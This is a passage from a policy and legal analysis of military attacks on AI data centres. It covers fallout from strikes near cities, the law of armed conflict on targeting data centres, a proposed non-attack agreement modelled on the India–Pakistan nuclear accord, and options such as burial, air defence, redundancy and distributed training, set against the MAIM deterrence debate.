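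Wind direction can matter more than distance from a target. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) modelled two 300-kiloton warheads striking each of China's 270 new silos near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. They estimated an average of 4.6 million deaths, even allowing for shelter. Strikes on the Ordos field, which has fewer than a third of the silos, caused 70% of the deaths. Ordos is about 700 km west of Beijing, and high-altitude winds usually blow east. In unfavourable winds, about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die.

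An attack on data centres would probably cause less fallout than an attack on silos, because data centres are much easier to destroy. Silos are hardened and underground, so an attacker has to explode a warhead at or near the ground to be confident of wrecking the missile. An ordinary data centre would not survive an explosion high in the air, and an air burst whose fireball stays clear of the ground makes negligible fallout. The burst would have to be fairly high to avoid fallout, as Philippe and Stepanov estimate that the low air bursts suitable for silos would still make about half as much as ground bursts, on average. Conventional weapons, which cause no fallout, would also be enough to destroy a data centre, as the 2026 attacks showed.

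Placing an above-ground data centre a few tens of kilometres from the nearest city would probably prevent most direct civilian deaths, even in a nuclear attack. Burying it deeply could undo this, because the attacker would again have a reason to use ground bursts. A government that allows very large underground data centres should therefore consider which cities are downwind. Hohhot, for example, would be a poor site because it lies between Ordos and Beijing.

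Remote land may also already contain military targets. China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) reports that data centres are multiplying in Hami. One of China's new missile silo fields is near that city. China might mistake missiles flying towards a data centre there for an attack on its nuclear forces, and its response could kill far more people than the strike itself. A policy of placing data centres away from cities should therefore also keep large ones well away from nuclear bases.

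### Whether a remote site invites attack

Placing data centres away from cities also removes a reason not to attack them. A leader who would hesitate to kill thousands of people in a suburb might be willing to destroy a building in a desert. A data centre's owner could see its civilian neighbours as protection, though the law of war requires states to keep military targets apart from civilians where they can.

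Attacks in 2026 suggest that this protection is weak once a war has begun. Russia struck data centres in Kyiv office buildings despite the people around them. The protection may be stronger in peacetime, when a state considering a limited strike wants to avoid a general war, but the 2026 attacks don't show whether it is.

Even if remote siting makes a strike more likely, the remote site in the example above would have to be struck 300 times as often as the suburban one for as many people nearby to die. No plausible loss of deterrence would increase strikes that much. The greater worry is that each strike could start a wider war, which might kill millions. But a strike that kills thousands of civilians is more likely to bring heavy retaliation than one that kills a few technicians.

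The net risk of a wider war depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving the site doubles the chance of a strike from 2% to 4% but cuts the chance that a strike escalates into a wider war from 10% to 4%. The chance of a wider war starting this way then falls from 0.2% to 0.16%. If the chance of escalation fell only to 6%, the overall chance would rise to 0.24%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. For nuclear strikes, or heavy ones close to a city, the case for remote siting looks strong because it would directly save many lives. For a precise conventional strike, it would save few lives nearby, and the effect on escalation could easily outweigh that benefit.

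Hendrycks and colleagues might even welcome some of the extra temptation to strike, because MAIM depends on believable threats, and a threat to hit an isolated building is easier to believe than a threat to hit a suburb. But a government that wants its own project to survive has a motive to build near people, which is one reason to doubt that building away from cities will spread without an agreement or a legal requirement.

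The American air force has seen an advantage in its missile silos attracting enemy fire. In 1978 General Lew Allen, then its chief of staff, described them as "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads. Remote data centres would use up little of an enemy's arsenal, because a few cheap drones can put one out of action, whereas an enemy needs at least one or two nuclear warheads for each silo.

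The comparison also raises a question of fairness. New Town, in North Dakota, is on a Native American reservation and has 14 missile silos within 20 miles. According to Scientific American, the air force's environmental report on replacing the missiles ran to more than 3,000 pages but did not discuss what would happen to such communities in an attack. Placing data centres away from cities puts fewer people in danger overall, but increases the danger to the small number who live nearby. Those people should at least hear about the risk before they decide whether to welcome a data centre.

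Some of the danger attributed to remoteness comes from size. The Modern War Institute article warns that huge rural campuses concentrate economic and military value in a handful of fixed sites, citing plans for 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 in Montana. A site that large would be a tempting target anywhere, and the remedy is to divide the computing among several sites, which can all be remote.

Relocation can also bring fighting to a new area. Taiwan is building data centres in the south of the island, away from crowded Taipei. Most analysts expect an invading Chinese army to aim for the main ports or the land around Taipei, but according to a Modern War Institute article, AI data centres could give it a reason to seize territory in the south as well. This risk is smaller in the United States, where an enemy would have little chance of capturing a data centre.

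### People who depend on the site

Placing compute away from cities does not help people who lose a service, and they were the largest group affected in 2026. Losing a remote site that runs hospital software is as harmful as losing an urban one.

The obvious answer is to train models at remote sites and keep essential services elsewhere, with copies in more than one place, but companies have not organised their data centres this way. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same AI data centre for experiments, training and serving customers, and three AI developers use Colossus 2.

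Separating training from inference may also become more expensive. Companies want to keep all their chips busy, which is easier at a campus that can switch between the two. Inference seems to be a growing share of the work. Brookings cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, although another analysis found the trend unclear. If the forecast is right, much of the capacity at remote sites will serve the public, and attacks on those sites will disrupt public use of AI as well as research.

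Harm can also spread through the power supply, since an attacker may hit the power station instead of the data centre. If the station also supplies homes, hospitals and water pumps, a strike meant to spare civilians could leave a whole region without electricity. This could do more harm than a direct hit on the data centre, particularly in winter.

Generating power on site reduces the danger. The Abilene campus has its own gas-fired plant but also draws on the grid through a very large substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). At Hyperion, the utility Entergy Louisiana expects to have two gas plants with a combined capacity of 1,508 megawatts running next to the campus by the end of 2028. Entergy also supplies the public, so the plants will presumably be part of the regional grid, and losing them could affect Entergy's other customers.

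A data centre's own power plant protects the neighbours only if they don't depend on it for electricity. Planners could require a large data centre to generate enough power for itself and to have a grid connection that the operator can cut quickly if the site comes under attack. American developers are already building dedicated plants faster than developers in most other big economies, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. But gas turbines are in short supply, so many new campuses will probably still share power with nearby towns.

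## The law on attacking and siting data centres

Under international law, governments face limits on attacking data centres and should also keep likely targets away from civilians. The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, so a state that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime because it feared the AI inside would have a very weak legal case. Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict governs how each side fights, and it binds aggressor and victim equally.

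The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. States outside the Protocol still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally practise and accept as binding. Customary law would govern a war between the United States and China, because a party owes the Protocol's duties only to other parties and to states that agree to apply it. The Protocol and customary law have much the same rules on most questions about data centres.

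### Whether a data centre is a military objective

Suppose a building hosts a bank's payment system, the patient records of several hospitals, and an AI system that an air force uses to choose targets. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls this kind of mix a "dual-use trap". But the term "dual-use" has no legal force. In law, the building is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not.

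A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, present use or intended future use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The building in the example almost certainly meets both conditions. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A data centre running such a system contributes to military action, and losing it would slow the targeting. The amount of civilian use makes no difference at this stage. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt gives the example of a power plant that meets the first condition because it supplies a command post, even if civilians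 use nearly all its electricity.

Real cases are harder because an attacker often doesn't know what a data centre hosts. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume the site is civilian. One reason for doubt about the sites in the Gulf, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, is that the United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its own military premises, unless an official authorises an exception.

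Lawyers disagree about whether a data centre that no armed force uses yet can lawfully be attacked, which matters a great deal for frontier AI. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US military academy, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a contract for military use can be enough to show an enemy's intentions, and that unusually powerful computers might qualify as targets because of what they could do. Just Security's analysis of the Iranian strikes gives a contract no weight by itself and requires that the site actually serve the armed forces or be almost certain to do so. Schmitt also rejects the view that a site can be attacked merely because it could be converted to military use.

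On the broad view, nearly any large AI data centre could become a target at the start of a war, since it could run military software. On the narrow view, a frontier project keeps its protection until there is good evidence that armed forces will use the site or the model being trained there. Such evidence may not be hard to find. Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly stayed in use during the American operation against Iran, according to Just Security.

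The United States also reads the first condition to cover objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Most states and scholars reject this broader reading because it could make almost any productive business a target. The reading could also work against the United States, whose own economy depends heavily on data centres.

Back-up copies make the second condition harder to judge. If the air force has copies of its system elsewhere, destroying one may achieve little. The Lieber Institute article suggests that the attacker might then lack the definite advantage it needs. Just Security's analysts think there would usually still be an advantage, but it would be small and so could justify less harm to civilians. On either view, an armed force that duplicates its systems gives some legal protection to the civilians who share a building with them, provided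 the enemy knows about the copies.

### Whether its parts can be judged separately

On a campus with several buildings, only those in military use can be targets. Schmitt compares this to a fuel depot where the armed forces use some of the tanks and civilians use the rest. An attacker may not treat a whole AI campus as a target just because one hall runs military software, nor may it treat a country's entire cloud industry as one objective.

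A single building is a harder case. Most lawyers think the whole structure becomes a military objective once any part of it does. A minority, including Schmitt, think the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that part. The two views will usually lead to the same result for a drone or missile attack on a data centre, because fire and water can ruin servers far from the point of impact.

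A data centre may not have a separate military part. According to Lawfare, cloud companies can store military and civilian data on the same hardware and keep them apart with software. A hospital and an air force might therefore share a machine without either knowing.

### Whether the civilian harm is excessive

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no ratio of deaths to advantage. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on what the attacker could have foreseen.

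The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, does count it. Foreseeable harm from a strike on the example building would count as follows under each approach.

| Harm | American and Israeli approach | ICRC approach |
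|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed or injured in or near the building | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighbouring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because hospital systems fail | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers inside the building | Does not count | Counts |
| Civilian data on those servers | Does not count | Counts if data are an object |
| Payments stop for a few days | Does not count | Does not count |

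The law gives little weight to lost services, the most widespread harm of the 2026 attacks. Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count. According to Just Security, losing access to bank accounts would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a system's loss of function can count without physical damage to the system. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* considers an operation that disrupted payments and customer service at a Russian retailer, and finds that a disruption lasting only days falls below the threshold on every reading.

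Lawyers also disagree about whether data are an "object" that an attack can damage. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, thought data too intangible to qualify. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* article on cyber war crimes lists the ICRC, Germany, Estonia and France among those that favour including data. If data are an object, the loss of the customer records that Amazon could not restore after the Gulf strikes is civilian damage in itself. Otherwise, only the ruined equipment and any physical harm that followed count.

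The law also requires attackers to consider only the harm they can foresee, and outsiders can rarely find out which services a data centre hosts. Ukrainian planners must have known that Yandex handled payments and taxis, but they may not have known that some diabetics' glucose monitors relied on it. Keeping customers' names secret is sensible security in peacetime, but in a war it can weaken the legal protection of people who depend on those customers' services.

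In the example, whether a strike on the building is proportionate would probably depend on how much the hospitals rely on its servers. If they can switch to a back-up within minutes, a strike on an active targeting system is likely to be proportionate, but if patients in intensive care depend on the servers, an attacker could hardly justify a strike that would interrupt the air force's work for only an hour.

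### Precautions in attack

An attacker must also take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm would not be excessive. It might use a cyber operation to cut off the air force's access, or strike only the hall that holds the military servers. Under the ICRC's approach, an attacker must consider such options to spare the civilian servers, while under the American and Israeli approach it must consider them only to protect people and other civilian objects.

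Article 57 of the Protocol also requires attackers to give an effective warning if circumstances permit. A warning would let the staff leave and the hospitals switch to other systems. But it would also give the air force time to move its software, so attackers would often say that circumstances did not permit a warning.

### The justifications for the 2026 strikes

Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. As Just Security notes, an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. If Iran was guessing that the Amazon sites had military uses, its legal case was weak.

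Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four major legal questions raised by the later Russian and Ukrainian attacks. Russia at least addressed the legal test in its public justification. Its defence ministry said that data centres belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar supplied high-speed internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). If that was true, the sites were in military use, and cutting the connection could have given Russia a definite advantage. But Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reported that by 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies. Russia needed a sound reason for attacking each data centre and had to weigh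 the harm to civilians.

After Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, President Zelensky told journalists "We hit back" and said he could not give all the details. Retaliation does not make a civilian object a military one, and the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine may have had evidence that the Yandex site served Russian forces, but Zelensky did not present any in these remarks. President Putin had used a similar argument for Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid, asking "But who started it?", according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) article on reprisals.

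### What the defender owes

Article 58 of the Protocol also places duties on the defender. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that a party to a conflict must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Customary law requires feasible precautions too, so the United States has a similar duty.

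This gives city avoidance a fairly weak basis in law. What counts as feasible depends partly on military needs. The siting rule also covers only military objectives, and an ordinary commercial data centre is not one when a company builds it. It may become one years later if an armed force starts using it, and by then nobody can move the building. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the danger to civilians in a war. A government that contracts to run targeting software in a suburban data centre can foresee this danger and could choose another site.

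A government may find it easier to move its military software than the data centre. South Korea has a separate data centre for its defence ministry, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data, according to Just Security. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the US Defense Department. Where sharing is unavoidable, armed forces could at least stay out of sites that host health or banking data. Unlike remote siting, these measures help people who depend on a data centre from far away.

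Separation has drawbacks, though. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. McKenzie and Massingham note in *Taking care* that even separate data centres may share cables and other networks. An attacker must still observe its duties even if the defender neglects its own.

### Military bases and nuclear plants

A military base is a good place for military AI because it keeps the target away from civilian systems, but it is a poor place for commercial computing. The Lieber Institute article warns that a data centre may become a military objective by standing somewhere of military significance, such as a base. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centres. A company that ran ordinary customers' computing there would be putting it inside a likely target.

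Article 56 of the Protocol restricts attacks on data centres near nuclear power stations. It prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, dams and dykes, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The same rule covers other military objectives nearby. Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo, for example, is close to a nuclear power station. Russia and Ukraine are both bound by Article 56, so even if the data centre was a military objective, Ukraine could not lawfully attack it in a way that might release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only in narrow circumstances, such as when the site gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it.

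Article 56 might therefore tempt a government to use a reactor as a shield, although it also requires states to try not to place military objectives near one. Lasley (2025) sets out two theories under which a nuclear facility combined with a cyber facility could lose its protection. The danger is greater in a war involving the United States, because Article 56 would not apply and customary law requires only "particular care" around such plants. Amazon owns a data centre campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and an enemy that wanted to disable the campus would have more legal freedom to attack there than Ukraine has at Balakovo.

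### The India–Pakistan agreement

Article 56 invites states to agree on further protection for nuclear plants. India and Pakistan, which are not parties to the Protocol, made such an agreement on 31 December 1988. During the 1980s Pakistan had feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Under the agreement, each country promises not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The promise covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, the two governments give each other the latitude and longitude of their sites. The agreement provides for no inspections and sets no penalties.

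India and Pakistan first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since, despite the Kargil war of 1999 and a four-day conflict in May 2025. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th. Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site. During the 2025 conflict, India struck an air base at Sargodha, near hills where some analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. India denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

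This record is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed. Bombing a reactor could have spread fallout over the attacker's own people and provoked a similar attack in return. The fighting also stayed limited, so neither side faced much pressure to break its promise. The lists are secret, and each government reportedly suspected that the other's first list left out an enrichment plant.

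### A non-attack agreement for data centres

An agreement not to attack data centres would need a clear rule about which sites qualify. Exchanging their coordinates would be easy, because large data centres are already visible to satellites. The agreement would have to ban cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes, and protect the power and cooling equipment that the servers need to run.

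The parties would also have to keep military systems out of the listed sites. There is a precedent in a 1999 protocol on cultural property, under which a state can obtain enhanced protection for an important monument if it declares that it will not use the monument for military purposes. Compliance would be much harder to check than a building's location, because military software can move into a data centre overnight and leave no visible trace. Inspectors might need access to customer records or to the machines themselves, which companies and governments would resist. The agreement could also require a warning, and time to remove a military system, before a site lost its protection, as the Geneva Conventions already do for hospitals.

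A state that feared a rival's AI would probably refuse to exempt the largest training sites from attack. MAIM depends on states being able to disable those sites, and a promise to leave them alone would let the leading state pull ahead there safely. The promise would be least believable when it mattered most, because a state that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a year would have little to lose by breaking it.

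India and Pakistan did exempt from attack facilities that could make material for bombs, but by 1988 neither could rely on a raid to keep the other from getting the bomb. India had tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan was close to having a weapon, if it did not have one already. A raid might still seem able to stop a rival's AI project, so a state would have more to gain from attacking it.

Governments could more plausibly exempt data centres that serve hospitals, banks, water systems and emergency services. A rival would give up little by sparing them, because hitting them would barely slow a frontier project. A training site might also qualify if its owner let inspectors confirm what it was training. That would give owners a reason to allow inspections, but the inspectors would have to be good enough to satisfy a frightened rival.

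The closest proposals from 2026 seem to concern separating military from civilian computing rather than making data centres immune from attack. In May SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, called for "a clear firewall between military and civilian uses" of data centres and for governments and operators to be open about what happens inside them. The ICRC has also been developing a digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of medical and relief organisations. An emblem could warn an attacker that hospitals depend on a site, but it would not protect the building if an air force also used it. A government can move its military systems out of shared data centres without waiting for a rival to agree.

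## Burying, dispersing, duplicating and defending compute

Remote siting spares people who would otherwise live near a data centre, but it does little for those who depend on the site's services and does not protect the computing itself. Burying, dispersing, duplicating or defending compute could make the loss of a data centre less likely or less serious.

| Measure | Cost and delay | Main limit | What it mainly protects |
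|---|---|---|---|
| Copies elsewhere | Spare servers and network links | Copies must be current and far apart | People who rely on a service |
| Air defence | Unclear, but can be added to existing sites | Some of a large attack gets through | The building and its staff |
| Underground building | Three to five times the building time | Power and cooling still need the surface | Chips and staff |
| Training over many sites | Under 1% of construction cost, up to 5% more training time | One lost site can stall ordinary training | The training run |

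### Copies of civilian services

AWS customers' recovery from the Gulf strikes depended largely on whether they had duplicated their data or servers. Storing a copy of the data is cheapest, but engineers may need hours or days to restore a working service from it. A second set of servers that is already running can take over in minutes, though it costs more because much of it stands idle.

The cost depends on how many sites the operator expects to lose. Suppose a company has six equal data centres and wants to keep everything running after losing one. The other five must be able to carry the full load, so the company needs 20% more capacity than it normally uses. To survive the loss of three, it needs 100% more. With twelve smaller sites, it needs 33% more to survive the loss of three.

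A company could, however, keep only its essential services running. If it had six sites and 20% spare capacity, as in the first case, and lost three, the others could still carry 60% of the usual load. Payments and medical systems would probably fit within that, as long as the company had copied their data to every site and decided beforehand to drop video and advertising first. Yandex had prepared to lose one of its six data centres, so such a plan might have kept its essential services going at little extra cost.

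Copies also need to be far enough apart that one attack can't reach them all. Users need a working connection to them too, since a hospital can't use a copy of its records that it can't connect to. After the Yandex strikes, a Russian deputy minister emphasised spare capacity for communications nodes and trunk lines, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026).

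Duplicating civilian services hardly affects the military balance. A second copy of a payment system doesn't help anyone train a frontier model, so a rival has little reason to fear it. But a backup site that also runs military software could become a target. Of the four measures, duplicating civilian services most deserves public money, and governments can do it whatever they think about protecting frontier AI.

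### Air defence

Data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. Yandex's sites apparently had some protection. Videos show small-arms fire at the attacking drones, probably from mobile teams or automatic turrets, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026). The drones still got through. None of the three sites was in the Moscow region, the only part of Russia with layered air defences. Meduza judges that defences at individual sites cannot repel massed strikes.

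Suppose a site's defences stop 90% of drones, each independently of the others, and the attacker sends 20. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Defences that stop 99% would still let at least one of the 20 through about 18% of the time, and the attacker can send more. Stopping a great power's ballistic missiles would take a much larger system, and national missile defence can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

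Cheaper measures may limit the damage from attacks that get through. In October 2026 Russia's digital development ministry approved guidance for all data centres in the country. It recommends stronger structures, anti-drone nets, jamming and making sites harder to see from the air, as Nikolaev (2026) reports in *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз*. Industry sources cited by EconoTimes estimated that protection work could raise the price of data centre services by about 10%, but it is unclear how much of the recommended work this would pay for.

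Protecting data centers from smoke may be more useful than defending them with guns. Soot may have reached the electronics of Yandex's supercomputers through cooling systems that draw in outside air, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Cleaning the electronics could take months, and replacing ruined chips could take years. If soot did much of the harm, air intakes that shut automatically and better fire barriers between halls could save a lot of equipment.

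Active defences can also endanger people nearby. Debris from a drone shot down over a suburb can fall on homes, jamming can disrupt phones and navigation, and an air-defence battery is itself a lawful target. These risks are easier to accept at a remote site.

### Underground building

The Russian guidance sorts data centres into three tiers. The top tier covers sites whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more, and the ministry recommends putting these underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). It accepts ordinary buildings for the other two tiers. This division seems reasonable, since many essential government systems, such as a land registry, are small enough to bury.

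Frontier training is much harder to bury. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long, so a site that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten underground. Even a six-year project would finish four years later than the surface site. If the largest surface sites kept doubling in capacity every ten months, which is doubtful, they would grow about 28-fold in those four years.

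The other difficulty with burial is heat, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The heat has to be released into the air or water through equipment that an attacker can find and hit, and the incoming power lines are exposed in the same way. Burial could therefore save the staff and the chips, which may be the hardest part to replace, but it could not guarantee that the work would continue. It might also lead a nuclear attacker to use ground bursts, which spread fallout.

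### Training over many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites looks much cheaper than burying it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A private 4,800 km fibre network would connect the sites.

Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their adjustments to the model, combine them and apply the result to every copy. In Epoch AI's example, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and the 100-day run needs about 1.8 million batches. To add no more than 5% to the training time, each exchange must take less than about a quarter of a second. Light travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so the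 main problem is the amount of data to send. The links would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

This plan solves a power shortage but doesn't by itself make training harder to stop. Every site has to wait for the others after each batch, so losing one site or cable could stall the whole run until engineers worked around it. A run dispersed this way might even be easier to interrupt than one on a single campus, since an attacker could choose among 23 sites and thousands of kilometres of cable.

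*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a method that copes better with losses. It divides the chips into groups that train separate copies of the model without waiting for one another. A central program regularly collects parts of each copy, merges them and sends back the result. The program needs only a minimum number of groups to report, so it can leave out a failed group and update that group when it returns.

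The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year on average. With all the chips in one group, the system did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could reconfigure itself around failures. With 16 groups, the figure rose to 86%. Models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

These results are promising, but they don't show how training would hold up under attack. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the simulated failures were random and temporary. A missile strike would knock out a whole site for months, perhaps along with its cables, and an attacker could target the central program if it had no backup. Losing sites would also slow the training. If 5 of 23 equal sites were lost at the start of a 100-day run, the other 18 would need about 128 days to finish it.

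A frontier project also cannot yet hide by spreading its training across thousands of ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the public internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. For now, a frontier project could be dispersed across perhaps a few dozen large sites, which satellites can see.

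### Spreading out while staying away from people

Spreading out targets can conflict with keeping them away from people. A developer who needs one site can look for an empty stretch of country, but one who needs 23 will look wherever there is spare electricity, much of which is near towns. This is why Epoch AI's hypothetical network runs from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia.

By the earlier figures for a nuclear explosion, a site in open country would have 390 people within 5 km, so 23 such sites would have about 9,000 people nearby in total. Moving one of them to a suburb would add about 118,000. Dispersing compute is therefore compatible with avoiding cities only if nearly every site is remote, so a government that encourages dispersal should apply the siting rule to every site.

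An attacker may also respond to dispersal by targeting something the sites share, such as a regional power grid or the chip supply, if hitting 23 data centres is too difficult. This strengthens the case for sites that can run on their own power.

### Whether frontier projects should stay vulnerable

Supporters of MAIM want each side's frontier projects to stay exposed to sabotage by the other. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

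Their case is strongest on timing. A state that knows it can disable a rival's project next year can wait, watch and negotiate. If the rival is building a bunker that will be out of reach once finished, the state has to decide whether to act before then, probably with less evidence about what the project is for. Any foreseeable shift in power creates the same kind of pressure. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use a cyberattack and would have less need for missiles.

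Critics reply that a vulnerable project is itself a temptation to attack. If a few cheap drones can cripple a rival's project, a leader may try it in a crisis because of a bad intelligence report. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks are a danger, but they attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, makes the deeper criticism that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If a project could bring world dominance, the threat of delay may not deter anyone. The attacker would then have to threaten things unconnected with AI, which would bring the two sides much closer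 to general war.

Growth in computing makes the attacker's problem worse. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months and an attack destroys 90% of it. If the chips and buildings already planned still arrived on time, the stock would return to its old level in about nine months. Cutting off the supply of chips as well would delay the recovery further, but the attacker would have to widen the war to do it.

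Sabotage is also hard to calibrate, because AI projects become dangerous gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an imperfect threat makes a reckless project slower and more expensive. MIRI would set limits earlier, on chip production or large concentrations of computing. So not all critics of MAIM want AI projects protected, and dispersing compute would also make MIRI's limits harder to enforce.

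Compute may end up dispersed whatever either side prefers. Epoch AI expects companies to favour single campuses while they can find the power, but to spread training over several sites once it needs more than about 10 gigawatts, a scale within its forecast for 2030. Rivals may find this less alarming than a bunker, because it has an obvious commercial purpose and happens gradually. The argument for keeping compute vulnerable is therefore fairly strong against a crash programme of underground building, but much weaker against ordinary dispersal.

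Iran's nuclear programme is a partial test of the claim about timing. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved uranium enrichment into a mountain at Fordow, and that Israel might have to act first. Israel held back, and Fordow wasn't attacked until 2025, when the United States bombed it. Burial created pressure for an early strike but didn't lead to one, perhaps because diplomacy offered another way to limit the programme.

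Better evidence on two points would help settle the dispute. The first is how long an attack delays AI development. Yandex's recovery will be informative, although sanctions make it an unusual case. An American or Chinese developer could learn more by switching off an entire site during a large distributed run. The case for leaving projects exposed is stronger if an attack reliably delays development by years, because a rival can then safely wait. If training recovers within weeks, exposed projects give rivals little reassurance, and MAIM loses much of its purpose.

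The other is how governments would react to a rival's protected project. War games with serving officials could compare a bunker under construction with a gradually dispersed network, and record whether players attack early, demand inspections or do nothing. MIRI's analyst reports that sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it in the exercises he had seen, though he calls the sample limited. Early attacks on the bunker would support Hendrycks and Khoja, while frequent attacks on exposed sites would support their critics.

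## When treaties on new weapons work

Before any war over AI, states can agree by treaty to limit the weapons they would use in it. Some treaties ban possession of a weapon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, by 2023. Other treaties cap the number of weapons. From 2011, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. A treaty can also restrict use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Britain and Germany held large stocks during the Second World War but never used them against each other.

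In wartime, a ban on possessing a weapon has an advantage over a ban on using it, because a state that wants to break the ban has to build the weapon first. If a treaty bans only use, a state can keep the weapon and decide to use it within hours. Either kind of treaty saves lives only if armed forces don't replace the forbidden weapon with something just as deadly.

### What states are willing to give up

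Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the success or failure of such treaties to their desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of upsetting the balance between states. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more horrible arsenals because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically. Arms control therefore succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

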